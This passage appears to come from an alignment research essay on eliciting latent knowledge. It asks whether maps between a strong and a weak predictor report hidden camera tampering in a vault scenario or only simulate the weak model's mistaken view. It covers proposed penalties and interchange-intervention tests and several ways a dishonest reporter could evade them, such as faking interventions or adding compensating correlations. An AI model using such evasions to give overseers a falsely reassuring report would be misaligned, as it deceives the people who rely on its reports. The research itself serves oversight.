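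Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with more data. With 1,024 captioned pictures, an image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million pictures to choose from, the overlap fell to 0.8%. That is still far above chance, but it suggests that the two models agree on broad categories and arrange the items within each category differently. Agreement on broad categories may not help distinguish a real diamond from a good copy, since both belong to the same one. Pairs of models that both learned from images, or both from text, kept their agreement as the collection grew, which is more encouraging for a chain of video predictors.

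Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for width and depth removed most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the spaces, but agreement about neighbours remained. Even similar shapes would not be enough for the vault, because a base reporter has to work on the translated state without retraining. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes a case where more data makes a model's representations of two languages similar in shape, but a probe trained on one language still fails on the other.

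Two models' internal states also agree less on unfamiliar inputs. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that alignment is highest on natural sentences and falls to 0.38 for lists of unconnected words and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Kim and colleagues likewise found the exact match for 99.8% or more of ordinary texts, but for only 64–79% of texts from datasets they hadn't trained on, partly because many of those texts resembled one another.

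*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that correlations between two networks can't establish what either represents. If M₁ and M₂ both track only the bright patch on the pedestal, their variables match perfectly, even though neither model's variables mean "diamond".

The test closest to the vault used world models, which predict what a camera will show after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained small predictors for five simulated environments, each on top of a different image-recognition network. Predictors built on transformer networks became more alike as they learned to predict, but one built on an older convolutional network did not. They then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another through small nonlinear maps, and used the combined predictor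 to plan a route.

In an easy maze, every combination of predictors succeeded at least 72% of the time. In a harder environment with a wall, the weakest of the three predictors succeeded 56% of the time by itself. Success fell to 0–2% when it began the computation and a stronger predictor finished, and was 42–50% in the reverse order. Li and colleagues conclude that a map can align two spaces but can't supply information that the first model never computed. A chain runs from strong to weak, which is the better order, but even in that order the combination did no better than the weak predictor alone.

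### When the stronger model knows better

In one experiment, translation did preserve a strong model's knowledge. Gorbett and Jana trained linear maps between the final states of two language models, then applied one model's output head, the layer that turns a state into a choice of words, to the other model's translated states. They used 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

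| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger alone | Weaker alone | Stronger model read through the weaker one's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | 70% | 42% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 270M | 58% | 22% | 49% |

In the second row, the combination answered 69 questions correctly and the small model answered 42. So on at least 27 questions, a map trained to reproduce the small model's states produced a correct answer where the small model had not. This is the best evidence so far that a concept map can transfer information that only the stronger model has.

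This experiment is easier than the vault case in two ways. First, the stronger model had finished its computation before the map took over, so the map had to transfer only the choice of an answer, which both models represent in much the same way. Second, the weaker model's errors probably came mostly from ignorance. When a model guesses, its mistakes follow no simple pattern, so a linear map can't reproduce them. In the vault case, a looped recording misleads M₁ in the same way every time, and a map could easily learn that pattern. The other experiments are barely relevant, because they mostly link models of similar ability on inputs that both understand, or score the result by its agreement with the receiving model.

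### A direct test

Experimenters could test the link claim in a simulated vault, where they would know about thefts that fool M₁ but not M₂:

1. Train M₁ and M₂ on videos of the vault, but show only M₂ any thefts behind looped recordings. Include clues in the planned actions, and later footage that reveals the theft.
2. Train a diamond probe on each predictor. Collect new thefts that M₂'s probe detects and M₁'s probe misses.
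3. Train c on ordinary videos only.
4. Translate M₂'s states on the collected thefts and give the results to M₁'s probe.

The score is the share of these thefts for which M₁'s probe now outputs "gone". A map that only reproduces M₁'s view scores 0%, and a faithful one scores 100%. With 300 thefts, the margin of error is at most about six percentage points.

Two controls would guard against a misleading score. The experimenters could replace M₂ with a second copy of M₁, trained from a different random start. That copy has no information about the thefts either, so any "gone" outputs would be noise. They could also play looped recordings while the diamond is still in place, to catch a map that outputs "gone" whenever M₂ detects something unusual.

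The experimenters could then mix some of the hidden thefts into the map's training data, with M₁'s mistaken states as the targets, because engineers with a real vault couldn't be sure they had removed every such case. If the score stays high when these make up 1% of the data, a few undetected thefts are tolerable. If it collapses at 0.01%, collecting more videos could make the map worse. The experimenters could also repeat the test with M₂ only slightly more capable than M₁, and then with much larger gaps, to see whether shorter steps make faithful translation easier to learn, which the case for a chain depends on.

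## How the map can fail by simulating the weak predictor

A map that scored 0% on this test would probably be a weak-model simulator. It would output what M₁ would compute from the observations and ignore all other information in M₂, just as ARC's human simulator answers as a person would. Engineers should expect this failure first because they train the map to match M₁'s activations.

### What the simulator does

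A weak-model simulator would handle a theft behind a looped recording as follows:

1. M₂ processes the video so far and the planned actions. Its internal state represents the recording, the theft, and the picture of a diamond that the camera will go on showing.
2. The map extracts only the observations from this state: the earlier video, the plan and the video that M₂ predicts.
3. The map runs M₁'s inference on these observations. M₁ can't detect the loop, so the result is a state in which the diamond is on the pedestal.
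4. The base reporter reads this state correctly and answers that the diamond is safe.

If O₂ extracts the observations from M₂'s state, and F₁ is M₁'s calculation from observations to an internal state, the simulator is

s(z₂) = F₁(O₂(z₂))

The predicted video matters because M₁ may not be able to tell what a complicated plan will do until it has the outcome. In the human version, Christiano and colleagues give the human labeler the whole video, including what happened after the plan. They train the reporter on internal states that the predictor computed with the same footage. When the AI is only considering a plan, there is no later footage, so the reporter has to work from the predictor's forecast. Engineers could likewise record M₁'s states after it has processed the footage of the outcome. The targets would then be more accurate than M₁'s forecasts, but still wrong about any tampering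 that the footage doesn't show.

A map can simulate M₁ without containing a copy of it. For example, the linear map that gave no weight to M₂'s hidden-theft activation behaved as a simulator, though it consisted of just two short sums.

### Wrong targets

The training target for each input is M₁'s own state, F₁ applied to the observations. The simulator calculates the same state, so its loss is zero. Simulation requires only that M₂'s state contains the observations in enough detail and that the map is large enough to reproduce M₁'s calculation. A faithful map matches the target wherever M₁ is right, but it incurs a loss wherever the observations mislead M₁.

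Suppose engineers collect a million inputs, M₁ is wrong about the diamond on 1% of them, and the engineers try to filter those out. The table shows how often each map disagrees with the targets for the diamond variable, assuming the filter never discards a good example.

| Misleading inputs removed | Inputs kept | Misleading inputs left | Faithful map marked wrong | Simulator marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
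| None | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0% |
| 90% | 991,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 99% | 990,100 | 100 | 0.01% | 0% |
| All | 990,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Filtering reduces the simulator's advantage, but even a perfect filter only produces a tie.

The examples that filtering misses are also the worst ones to keep. Engineers can find many of M₁'s mistakes by waiting for footage that contradicts it, as when the thief's screen rips. They are much less likely to find a video loop that runs until the thief has left and the camera has been replaced. The last 100 misleading inputs would therefore mostly be the kind of tampering that the chain is supposed to reveal.

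People can reduce this problem by declining to judge, since ARC would penalise only the answers that a person is confident are wrong. This rule is limited because few forecasts are clearly wrong. If the diamond stays in the room, a person may not be able to say that a forecast that gave this a 10% chance was a mistake. But someone who can't follow a plan at least knows it, and can leave the example out.

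M₁ cannot leave an example out, because it computes a number for every activation on every input. Engineers could discard the inputs on which its diamond variable is close to the middle of its range. This would remove doubtful cases but would miss a good loop, because a good loop makes M₁ confident. They could also discard every video in which a strong AI ran the vault. That would probably remove most of the dangerous examples, but also most of the extra training data that was the main reason for using M₁ instead of a person.

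### A proof with causal influence diagrams

Friedl and colleagues show that a more capable learner doesn't solve the problem of wrong targets. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. Some of its nodes stand for facts about the world, some for an agent's decisions, and some for the reward. The evaluator in their diagrams can be any mechanism that scores answers, so M₁ can take this role. A diagram for the vault would contain:

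- **Y**, whether the diamond is really there;
- **V**, the observations, which depend on Y and on any tampering;
- **E**, M₁'s diamond variable, which depends on V;
- **D**, the map's output, which depends on M₂'s state;
- **U**, the reward, which is 1 if D and E are equal and 0 otherwise.

No arrow leads directly from Y to U. The diamond affects the reward only through M₁'s interpretation of the video.

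An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. During a looped recording, for example, M₂'s state might imply a 98% chance that the diamond is gone and a 99.9% chance that M₁'s variable is at "present". Answering "gone" then earns an average reward of 0.001, while answering "present" earns 0.999. The proof of the first theorem is essentially this comparison. An agent that always maximizes its average reward has to give the evaluator's answer, even when its own best guess about the truth is different.

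Random mistakes don't reward the map for simulating the predictor. If a tired person presses the wrong button in 5% of thefts, the honest answer "gone" still scores highest, at 0.95. M₁'s mistakes are never random, so a map that can recover the observations can in principle predict every one of them.

Friedl and colleagues also show when rewards do encourage honesty. They imagine a football referee who relies on the linesmen to decide whether a player is offside. If an infallible video review later rewards every correct call, the referee does best by always giving the most likely answer, and so is honest even when the linesmen are mistaken. But if the review always misjudges players at the edge of the picture, a referee who knows this would earn more by copying the misjudgement. M₂'s map is in the same position when a loop fools M₁.

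The second theorem is about an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. Its proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of agreeing with the evaluator. Both goals have the same best answers on the training inputs, but they diverge on the first input that fools the evaluator. The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is.

The first theorem applies only to agents that act optimally under every change in their environment. A linear map is far too limited to do this, which may partly explain why linear maps between language models preserved some of the stronger model's correct answers in the exam experiment. The theorem therefore describes what engineers should expect as they make the map more powerful, which is a reason to keep it small.

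### Both maps in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues make the two reporters precise with an example in the Game of Life. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The predictor represents every cell, but the human observers are told only the number of live cells in each large square.

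The observers explain these counts with a short list of objects and rules. One kind of object has five cells and moves diagonally. An "active" region grows and shrinks at random. At each step, it has a 2% chance of emitting one of these five-cell objects and a 10% chance of settling into a stable region. The observers don't know that each object is a particular pattern of cells.

M₁ can replace the observers. Its internal state is then a list of objects and their movements, which it infers from the counts, while M₂'s state records which cells are alive at each step. A faithful map looks in M₂'s cells for the patterns that correspond to M₁'s objects. A map that simulates M₁ instead counts the live cells in each square and infers the objects from those totals, as M₁ would.

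An earlier essay, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, describes a deceptive pattern. Thick walls of still life, which never changes, protect a glider. An adversary converts part of a wall into "soup", a churning mass of cells that regulates itself to keep its live-cell count constant. Observers who see only the counts infer that the wall is intact, but the adversary can then get through it and disturb the glider.

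A blinker, which is a row of three live cells, is a much simpler pattern that also keeps a constant number of live cells while it moves. At each step its two end cells die and the cells on the other two sides of the middle one come alive, so the row turns 90 degrees. A block is a two-by-two group of live cells that never changes. A square with 1,000 well-separated blinkers and a square with 750 blocks therefore both contain 3,000 live cells at every step.

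Suppose M₁ has learned that 90% of squares are still, and that an active square's count stays the same from one frame to the next only one time in 50. It receives five frames, each with a count of 3,000. The probability that an active square would produce these four repeats is 1/50⁴, or one in 6.25 million. M₁ therefore assigns a probability of about one in 56 million to the square being active.

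| What is in the square | Live cells in successive frames | M₁'s own state | Simulator | Faithful map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 blocks | 3,000, 3,000, 3,000 | Still | Still | Still |
| Ordinary soup | 3,000, 2,914, 3,067 | Active | Active | Active |
| 1,000 blinkers | 3,000, 3,000, 3,000 | Still | Still | Active |

For the blinkers, the faithful map compares M₂'s cells at one step with those at the next. Because 2,000 cells have died and 2,000 others have come alive, it outputs "active". If this square is in the training data, the target is "still", so training penalises the correct output.

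If the boards start at random, the training data will probably contain only blocks and ordinary soup, and the two maps will fit it equally well. In its later work on gliders, the Alignment Research Center notes that someone could build a machine in the Game of Life to convince observers that a glider is present, but that these machines account for an extremely small share of what sensors record on random boards. An AI that searches for plans with good-looking results could produce such machines much more often.

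### Which map is cheaper

When the two maps fit the training data equally well, training may favour the one with the shorter description or the one that runs faster. For the blinkers, either preference should lead to the faithful map, because checking whether any cell changes is easier than reproducing M₁'s inference.

Naming an object is harder, because a faithful map has to specify what each kind of object looks like cell by cell. Its description therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns. Christiano and colleagues assume that reading off the observations is easy, so most of the simulator's work is inference. The simulator's rules of behaviour grow more slowly, because "moves diagonally" is as short a rule for a huge spaceship as for a glider. Running time follows the same pattern if the counts become coarser as the objects grow, because the faithful map must check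 every cell in a pattern while the simulator works only with the counts.

The table uses invented figures for a world with five kinds of object. The faithful map needs one bit and one checking step for each cell in a pattern. M₁'s rules take 2,000 bits, and its inference takes 10,000 steps, whatever the size of the patterns.

| Cells in each pattern | Faithful map: length | Simulator: length | Faithful map: time | Simulator: time |
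|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 bits | 2,000 bits | 45 steps | 10,000 steps |
| 1,000 | 5,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 50,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 50,000 steps | 10,000 steps |

With nine cells, enough for a glider, the faithful map is shorter and faster than the map that simulates the weak predictor, but with 10,000 cells it is longer and slower. In the middle row it is longer but faster, so which map training favors depends on whether training puts more weight on length or time.

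The faithful map could still fit the wrong targets in the training data perfectly by storing a list of the inputs on which it has to give M₁'s mistaken answer, but the list would make the map longer. After a filter that removes 99% of the misleading inputs, the list has to pick out 100 inputs from 990,100, which takes about 1,500 bits. The faithful map in the top row would still be shorter than the simulator. After a filter that removes only 90%, the list takes about 11,400 bits, and the simulator is shorter in every row.

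More data of the same quality makes the problem worse. With a hundred times as many inputs and the better filter, the list of exceptions would take nearly 150,000 bits, while the simulator would stay the same length. Neural network training favours short descriptions only roughly, so these figures are just a guide to whether each change helps or hurts. They suggest that engineers should put more effort into removing M₁'s mistakes than into collecting more videos.

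### Whether the weak predictor is harder to simulate than a person

The main argument for the chain is that neighbouring predictors are nearly equal in complexity, so simulating the weaker one still takes a lot of computation. If each predictor is twice the size of the one below it, rerunning the weaker one takes about half as much computation as running the stronger one.

A strong predictor is also more likely to contain a model of people than one of M₁. People appear in the world it forecasts, so it has to learn how they reason. Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse this knowledge. M₁ doesn't normally appear in videos of the vault, so M₂ has no comparable reason to model it.

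M₂ may already do many of M₁'s calculations, especially if M₁ is an early snapshot of it, and the map could reuse them. M₁'s weights can also be copied, unlike a person's model of the world. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a similar problem for a single AI that has to learn both the real world's rules and the human model to answer questions. Once it has both, running the human model on predicted observations takes very few additional bits, whereas the intended translation still has to be learned. In a chain, both models exist before anyone trains the map. If engineers count only what the map adds to the two models, the description of the simulator is little more than "run M₁ on the predicted video".

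Whether training penalizes the copy depends on how engineers connect the networks. A separate map that starts with random weights has to learn M₁'s calculation from examples, and a penalty on the size of its weights applies to the whole calculation. If engineers instead insert the map's output into an early layer of M₁ and run the remaining layers, that layer may represent little more than the picture. The map could then pass on the predicted video, and M₁ would make the mistaken inference itself. Engineers should therefore choose a layer at which M₁ already represents the diamond separately from its appearance.

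Even without copying, a large model can have a short description. The Game of Life has only a few rules, which apply to boards of any size. Neural networks can also reuse the same weights many times. A convolutional layer that uses 3-by-3 patches to turn 64 features per pixel into 64 new ones has 36,864 weights, not counting offsets, but produces 64 million activations on a million-pixel image. So M₁ could have nearly as many activations as M₂ but take far fewer bits to specify.

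Christiano and colleagues use the same observation against one of their own proposals for the human version. However, they note that a predictor also needs to know which starting conditions are likely, including what people are like, and that this knowledge can't be described briefly. They consider the question unsettled. M₁ needs this knowledge too, so its description probably has a minimum length, but nobody knows how that compares with the length of a faithful map.

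Comparing running times gives a better reason for optimism, because reusing weights doesn't reduce the number of calculations. If M₁ has a billion parameters and uses each once, a full run takes about two billion arithmetic operations. A linear map from 4,000 activations of M₂ to 2,000 of M₁ takes about 16 million, less than one hundredth as many. The faithful translation loses this advantage if it is complicated, or if the simulator can reuse most of M₂'s calculations.

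The human version has an advantage here because a human simulator that has to reason as well as possible might become very slow on extremely hard inferences from observations, such as working out a message from its encrypted form. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could exploit this slowness. But M₁'s inference takes a fixed number of operations however difficult the video is, so simulating it takes no more computation on harder videos.

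### Cheating with a model in between

A map could also use a model that is better than M₁ but much weaker than the strong predictor. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility for a reporter that has to pass consistency checks, in which people look for suspicious patterns across its answers to many inputs. To adjust its answers convincingly, a dishonest reporter has to identify where the human model's expectations are wrong. It could do this by running the full predictor on many inputs, but that would take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues point out that an intermediate model could find the same errors with much less.

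In their example, the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If the compute for a run is proportional to model size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 1/500,000 of the compute of a single run of the predictor. The reporter could therefore check the human model very thoroughly and still use much less compute than a direct translator that has to examine the whole predictor.

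A map that goes directly from a very strong predictor to M₁ could fail in the same way. It could use a model of size 2N to correct M₁'s crudest mistakes, so it would report a photograph held over the lens but miss an attack on the transistors. This map would look more faithful than one that only simulates the weak model, and it might pass tests that use only simple tampering.

Short steps make it harder for the map to simulate the weak predictor. If M₁ has size N and M₂ has size 2N, any model in between is at least half the size of M₂, so running it many times would take more compute than running M₂ once. This is an advantage of the chain over a direct translation. But getting from N to 10¹²N takes about forty doublings, and a simulator at any step could conceal a theft.

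### How serious the mistakes are

Simulating a weaker predictor that is almost as capable as the stronger one should also do less harm than simulating a person. The weaker predictor will be fooled less often, and the map will miss only what the stronger predictor alone knows. For example, if the weaker predictor already understands looped recordings, a map that simulates it will report them.

The benefit depends on how plans are chosen. Suppose one random plan in a million fools the weaker predictor, and one in two million keeps out a skilled thief. A search through ten million plans would find about ten that only appear to work and five that do. If the simulator gives all fifteen the same answer and the AI picks one at random, the diamond is lost two times in three.

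If a better predictor were fooled by only one plan in ten million, the search would find one deceptive plan and five good ones, and the risk would fall to one in six. But if the thief were ten times as hard to keep out, the risk would go back to two in three. An error rate measured on random plans is therefore a poor measure of the danger by itself. Engineers would also need to know how many plans really protect the diamond, and they can't count these without a map that reports the thefts.

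## Penalties and tests that separate translation from simulation

When a faithful map and a weak-model simulator fit the training data almost equally well, engineers can change the training objective or examine the trained map. Penalties are the natural place to start because they add only one term to the loss.

### Penalties on size and computing time

With a penalty R(c), training minimises

L(c) + λR(c)

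where L(c) is the error in matching M₁'s activations and λ sets the weight of the penalty. R(c) can be the sum of the map's squared weights, which is a rough measure of complexity, or the number of operations the map performs. Christiano and colleagues would try many combinations of such measures, since nobody knows which one favours translation.

The penalty has to do more than break a tie, because some of M₁'s mistakes will remain in the data. Suppose M₁ is wrong about the diamond on 0.01% of inputs, and each disagreement adds 1 to the squared error. The faithful map's average loss is then 0.0001 higher than the simulator's, so training favours the faithful map only if

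λ × (R(simulator) − R(faithful map)) > 0.0001

If λ is too large, the cheapest map ignores M₂ altogether and always outputs M₁'s average state.

Using M₁ as the target lets engineers estimate how complex the simulator would be, which nobody can measure for a person. They can train a network to produce M₁'s state from the video and the plan alone. This gives only an upper limit, because a simulator that reuses M₂'s calculations could be simpler. Penalties on length and running time both wrongly favour the simulator whenever translation is longer and slower than simulation.

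Christiano and colleagues also propose penalising a reporter that works with many different predictors. A translator depends on where the predictor stores each concept, so it stops working if those variables move. A simulator needs only the variables that hold the video, so it keeps working when the others move. But a simulator can evade the penalty by comparing a few of the predictor's activations with stored values and outputting nonsense unless they match. These checks make it work with only one predictor and add little complexity. They fail to evade the penalty only if the stored values take up a lot of space, and they need little space if the predictor has a short description.

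### Penalties on late variables

A predictor computes the video last, after working out the events it shows. A simulator needs the video, but a translator can stop once the predictor has computed the theft. Engineers could therefore penalize a map for all the computation M₂ did to produce the activations the map reads, plus the map's own computation.

In ARC's counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The robber is competent enough to leave no trace and will steal it only if nobody can notice.

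| Stage of M₂'s computation | What the camera will show | Where the diamond will be |
|---|---|---|
| The robber makes the camera show a safe diamond from now on | Known | Unknown |
| The robber decides whether to steal | Known | Nearly known |
| The robber leaves | Known | Known |

If each stage takes a million operations, a faithful map needs two or three million. A map that outputs "present" once it is clear that observers will believe the diamond is safe needs only one million. If this shortcut saves computation on any training input, the penalty favors it.

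When the target is a machine, the penalty's effect also depends on when engineers record M₁'s state. If they record it after M₁ has processed footage of the outcome, the simulator needs M₂'s predicted video, and the penalty works as intended apart from the robber's shortcut. If M₁ has processed only the earlier video and the plan, the simulator can take both from M₂'s inputs, which are available before M₂ computes anything, so the penalty falls mainly on the faithful map.

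Some entries in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest tried to hide the video from the reporter. One version compresses the predictor's state until another network can no longer reconstruct the video from it, and the reporter has to answer questions from what remains. ARC replied that the compressor could do the simulation itself by working out what a person would believe, storing only those beliefs and discarding everything else. This would compress the state very efficiently, although it may take too much computation in practice. Simulation is easier with a concept map, because M₁'s state is already a compact summary of the video.

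### Penalties on sudden jumps

Sam Marks won a prize for a penalty on discontinuity. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief covers the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Putting up the screen takes one second in the first theft, half a second in the next, then a quarter, and so on. In the sixth, it takes 1/32 of a second, which can fit between two frames of a camera that records 30 frames a second. An observer notices the first five thefts and misses the sixth, so a simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "present", while a translator's answer stays "gone" because the events in the vault have hardly changed.

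Engineers could look for pairs of inputs on which M₂'s states z and z′ are close together, and penalise large differences in the map's output:

R(c) = average over pairs of ‖c(z) − c(z′)‖² / ‖z − z′‖²

This penalty is easier to apply to M₁ than to a person, because M₁'s activations can show a small jump that a yes-or-no answer would not. But if the sixth theft is in the training data, M₁'s own state jumps too, so the penalty has to outweigh the error from not matching it.

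The approach fails if similar states of M₂ don't represent similar situations. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses the meaning, so a faithful map has to give very different outputs for nearly identical states. Physical events can also be discontinuous in this sense, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum greatly changes where it is a few seconds later.

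### Suspicious correlations

A simulator's mistakes can also leave a pattern across many inputs. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera's software. M₂ accounts for this risk and gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. M₁ represents the memory access but not its significance, and gives each event a 1% chance. M₂ therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe about 50% of the time, compared with 2% for M₁.

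When the diamond does look safe, M₁ assigns equal probability to the two explanations. A simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence about 25% of the time, but both together less than 1% of the time, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. They rarely occur together because either explanation is enough to account for the safe-looking diamond. A faithful map reports tampering 49% of the time, a defence 1% of the time, and both 0.5% of the time, as independence implies.

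Engineers could penalise this kind of negative correlation wherever M₁ underestimates how often the diamond will look safe. They can find those cases by running both predictors on the same plans. With a human in place of M₁, they would have to infer the person's expectations from the reporter's answers.

A map could still score well without translating faithfully if it started from the simulator's output and added a correlation in the opposite direction. ARC points out that the result would look even more consistent than a faithful translation.

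### Matching how the models change

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to the states of one model of the world, and which then adopts a better model. De Blanc's method uses consistency to find a map between the two models, choosing the one under which they behave most alike, and uses that map to carry the goal over.

Each model has a finite number of states. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Write T₁ˣ and A₁ for the weak model, T₂ˣ and A₂ for the strong one, f for the map from strong states to weak ones, and g for a map back. The method chooses f and g to minimise

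Σₓ D(T₂ˣ ‖ g T₁ˣ f) + Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ f T₂ˣ g) + D(A₂ ‖ A₁ f) + D(A₁ ‖ A₂ g)

The product g T₁ˣ f translates a strong state into a weak one, uses the weak model to predict the effect of the action, and translates the result back. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over the columns of the matrices. For two columns of probabilities p and q, the divergence is Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero if the columns are identical.

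Suppose M₁'s states are "present" and "missing", M₂'s are the unlabelled a and b, and the only action is to wait a day. Each column gives the probabilities for the next day:

```
M1         present  missing        M2      a      b
present      0.9      0.2          a      0.8    0.1
missing      0.1      0.8          b      0.2    0.9
```

If f sends a to "missing" and b to "present", and g reverses this, then g T₁ f equals T₂ exactly and the transition terms are zero. If f instead sends a to "present" and b to "missing", the transition terms add up to 0.23 bits. The method finds the right translation without labels because only b is as persistent as "present".

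De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the end cells of the new corridor to those of the old one and split the middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. An agent that wanted to stand at the right-hand end would still go there.

This method suits a machine target, because nobody can write down a person's transition matrix. But it is practical only for small models, because each transition matrix needs a row and a column for every possible state.

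ARC raises the more serious objection that the method maps a tampered world to the world it imitates. For example, M₂ might have a third state in which the diamond is missing but a looped recording makes the camera show one 99% of the time. M₁ predicts that the camera will show a diamond 99% of the time if it is present and 1% of the time if it is missing. Mapping the third state to "present" adds nothing to D(A₂ ‖ A₁ f), but mapping it to "missing" adds 6.5 bits.

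The objection is weaker if M₁ has a state for "missing, but the picture is false". The new state can then map to a state that predicts the right picture. If the available actions include sending a guard to touch the diamond, the transition terms also favour mapping to it over "present". So the method could translate tampering correctly if M₁ can represent it and some action would expose it. If no action would expose the tampering, the two models' behaviour gives no reason to prefer the right answer.

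### A map that commutes with prediction

Viteri, in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, adapted the idea to neural networks in an entry for ARC's contest. Let step₁ and step₂ be the functions by which each predictor updates its state after a new observation. Viteri's loss compares two routes from a state z₂ of the strong predictor:

distance between c(step₂(z₂, o₂)) and step₁(c(z₂), o₁)

One route updates M₂ and then translates, while the other translates and then updates M₁. The observations o₁ and o₂ come from the same moment in the world. A second term gives more weight to errors that matter to the human's goals.

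The loss never uses the state that M₁ reached by itself, so it seems to avoid M₁'s mistakes, but it doesn't always determine the map. If both models have only the states "diamond" and "no diamond", and each state simply persists, the correct map and one that swaps the states fit equally well. Viteri expected such ties to be rare in models with many connections between states, and thought that for the same reason states with and without tampering would have different neighbours, so a good map would distinguish them. But Viteri accepted that if a person would be fooled in even one step of prediction, the method would learn a "white lie" that leads the person to the right next observation.

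A worse problem is that a weak-model simulator always has zero loss. It translates M₂'s state into the state M₁ would have reached from the observations so far. Updating that state on the next observation gives the same result as updating M₂ first and then translating, even when the observations are misleading. A faithful map may have a higher loss, because after it translates M₂'s state as "gone", a new picture of a safe diamond could push M₁'s state back towards "present".

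Viteri planned to test the method in the Game of Life with two neural networks. Both would see a coarse version of the board, such as the maximum of each two-by-two block, and the strong network would train for longer. One measure of success was how well the strong network's state could be reconstructed from the translated one. A later version of the plan used a better measure: whether the translated state helps the weak network predict what it will see next. A translator that only simulates the weak network can't improve these predictions, because it supplies the state the weak network would have reached anyway.

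Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at why a map's outputs are consistent. Suppose the outputs show that a diamond present at one minute is usually still present at the next. In a faithful map, this consistency could come from a strong connection between two of M₂'s activations, one for each minute, whereas in a simulator it comes from M₁'s inference, which produces a story where objects stay put. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* develops this idea but says that researchers still lack an adequate definition of an explanation.

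### Changing a concept in both models

Interventions test such connections directly. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model correctly describes how a complicated one works, and its main test is the interchange intervention. For example, suppose a network adds 27 and 64 to get 91. If it has a variable for carrying a one, that variable is on for this sum and off for 18 plus 11. Copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should make the network answer 81.

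To apply the test to a concept map, engineers would do the following:

1. Run both predictors on a base video, in which the diamond stays put, and on a source video, in which a thief takes it.
2. Copy M₁'s diamond variable from the source run into the base run, and let M₁ finish its forecast.
3. Do the same in M₂ with the part of its state that the map links to the diamond variable.
4. Check whether the two forecasts change in the same way.

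*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of new pairs that pass. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to find the relevant part of the state by gradient descent, even if it is spread over many activations. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extended the approach to pairs of neural networks. The method transfers activity in both directions and measures the match by how each network then behaves. Another version works when researchers can't alter one of the systems, as with most brains. That version would be needed if a person were the receiver, but not for M₁, which researchers can alter.

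Demski's prize-winning proposal is a related test for human reporters. It searches for the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes one of the reporter's answers, then checks whether the other answers are still plausible. The Alignment Research Center found two ways for it to fail. If each answer depends on activations scattered across the predictor, it is hard to make a precise change. The reporter could also fake the intervention by treating a fixed part of the predictor's state as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. When someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as an instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who has been told this. Altering the signal is a smaller change than altering everything related to the diamond, so the search selects it, and all the reporter's answers then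 look plausible.

An interchange intervention makes this harder, because the new values come from a real run on another video rather than from a search for the smallest change. Engineers can also compare M₂'s forecast with M₁'s, a comparison that doesn't involve the reporter. But training still determines which part of M₂'s state to exchange, and that part can pass the test for the wrong reason.

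### When any network passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is unavoidable if the map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, every network then matches every algorithm that computes the same outputs. The main assumptions are that the network's layers keep all the information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some setting that produces it. The map can then compute the algorithm's variables from the input and choose activations that produce the required answer, even if the network doesn't use the algorithm.

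They also trained such maps. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a powerful nonlinear map, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, though they couldn't do the task. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, a small untrained network scored over 80%. Linear maps came close to a perfect score on the language task only when the model had finished training.

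In the vault example, a powerful map could therefore find M₁'s variables in a network that has learned nothing about diamonds. Engineers should repeat every intervention test on an untrained copy of M₂. If the map scores as well there, the test is not evidence of what M₂ has learned. Testing the map on new inputs is another safeguard. The learned map no longer worked well when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences.

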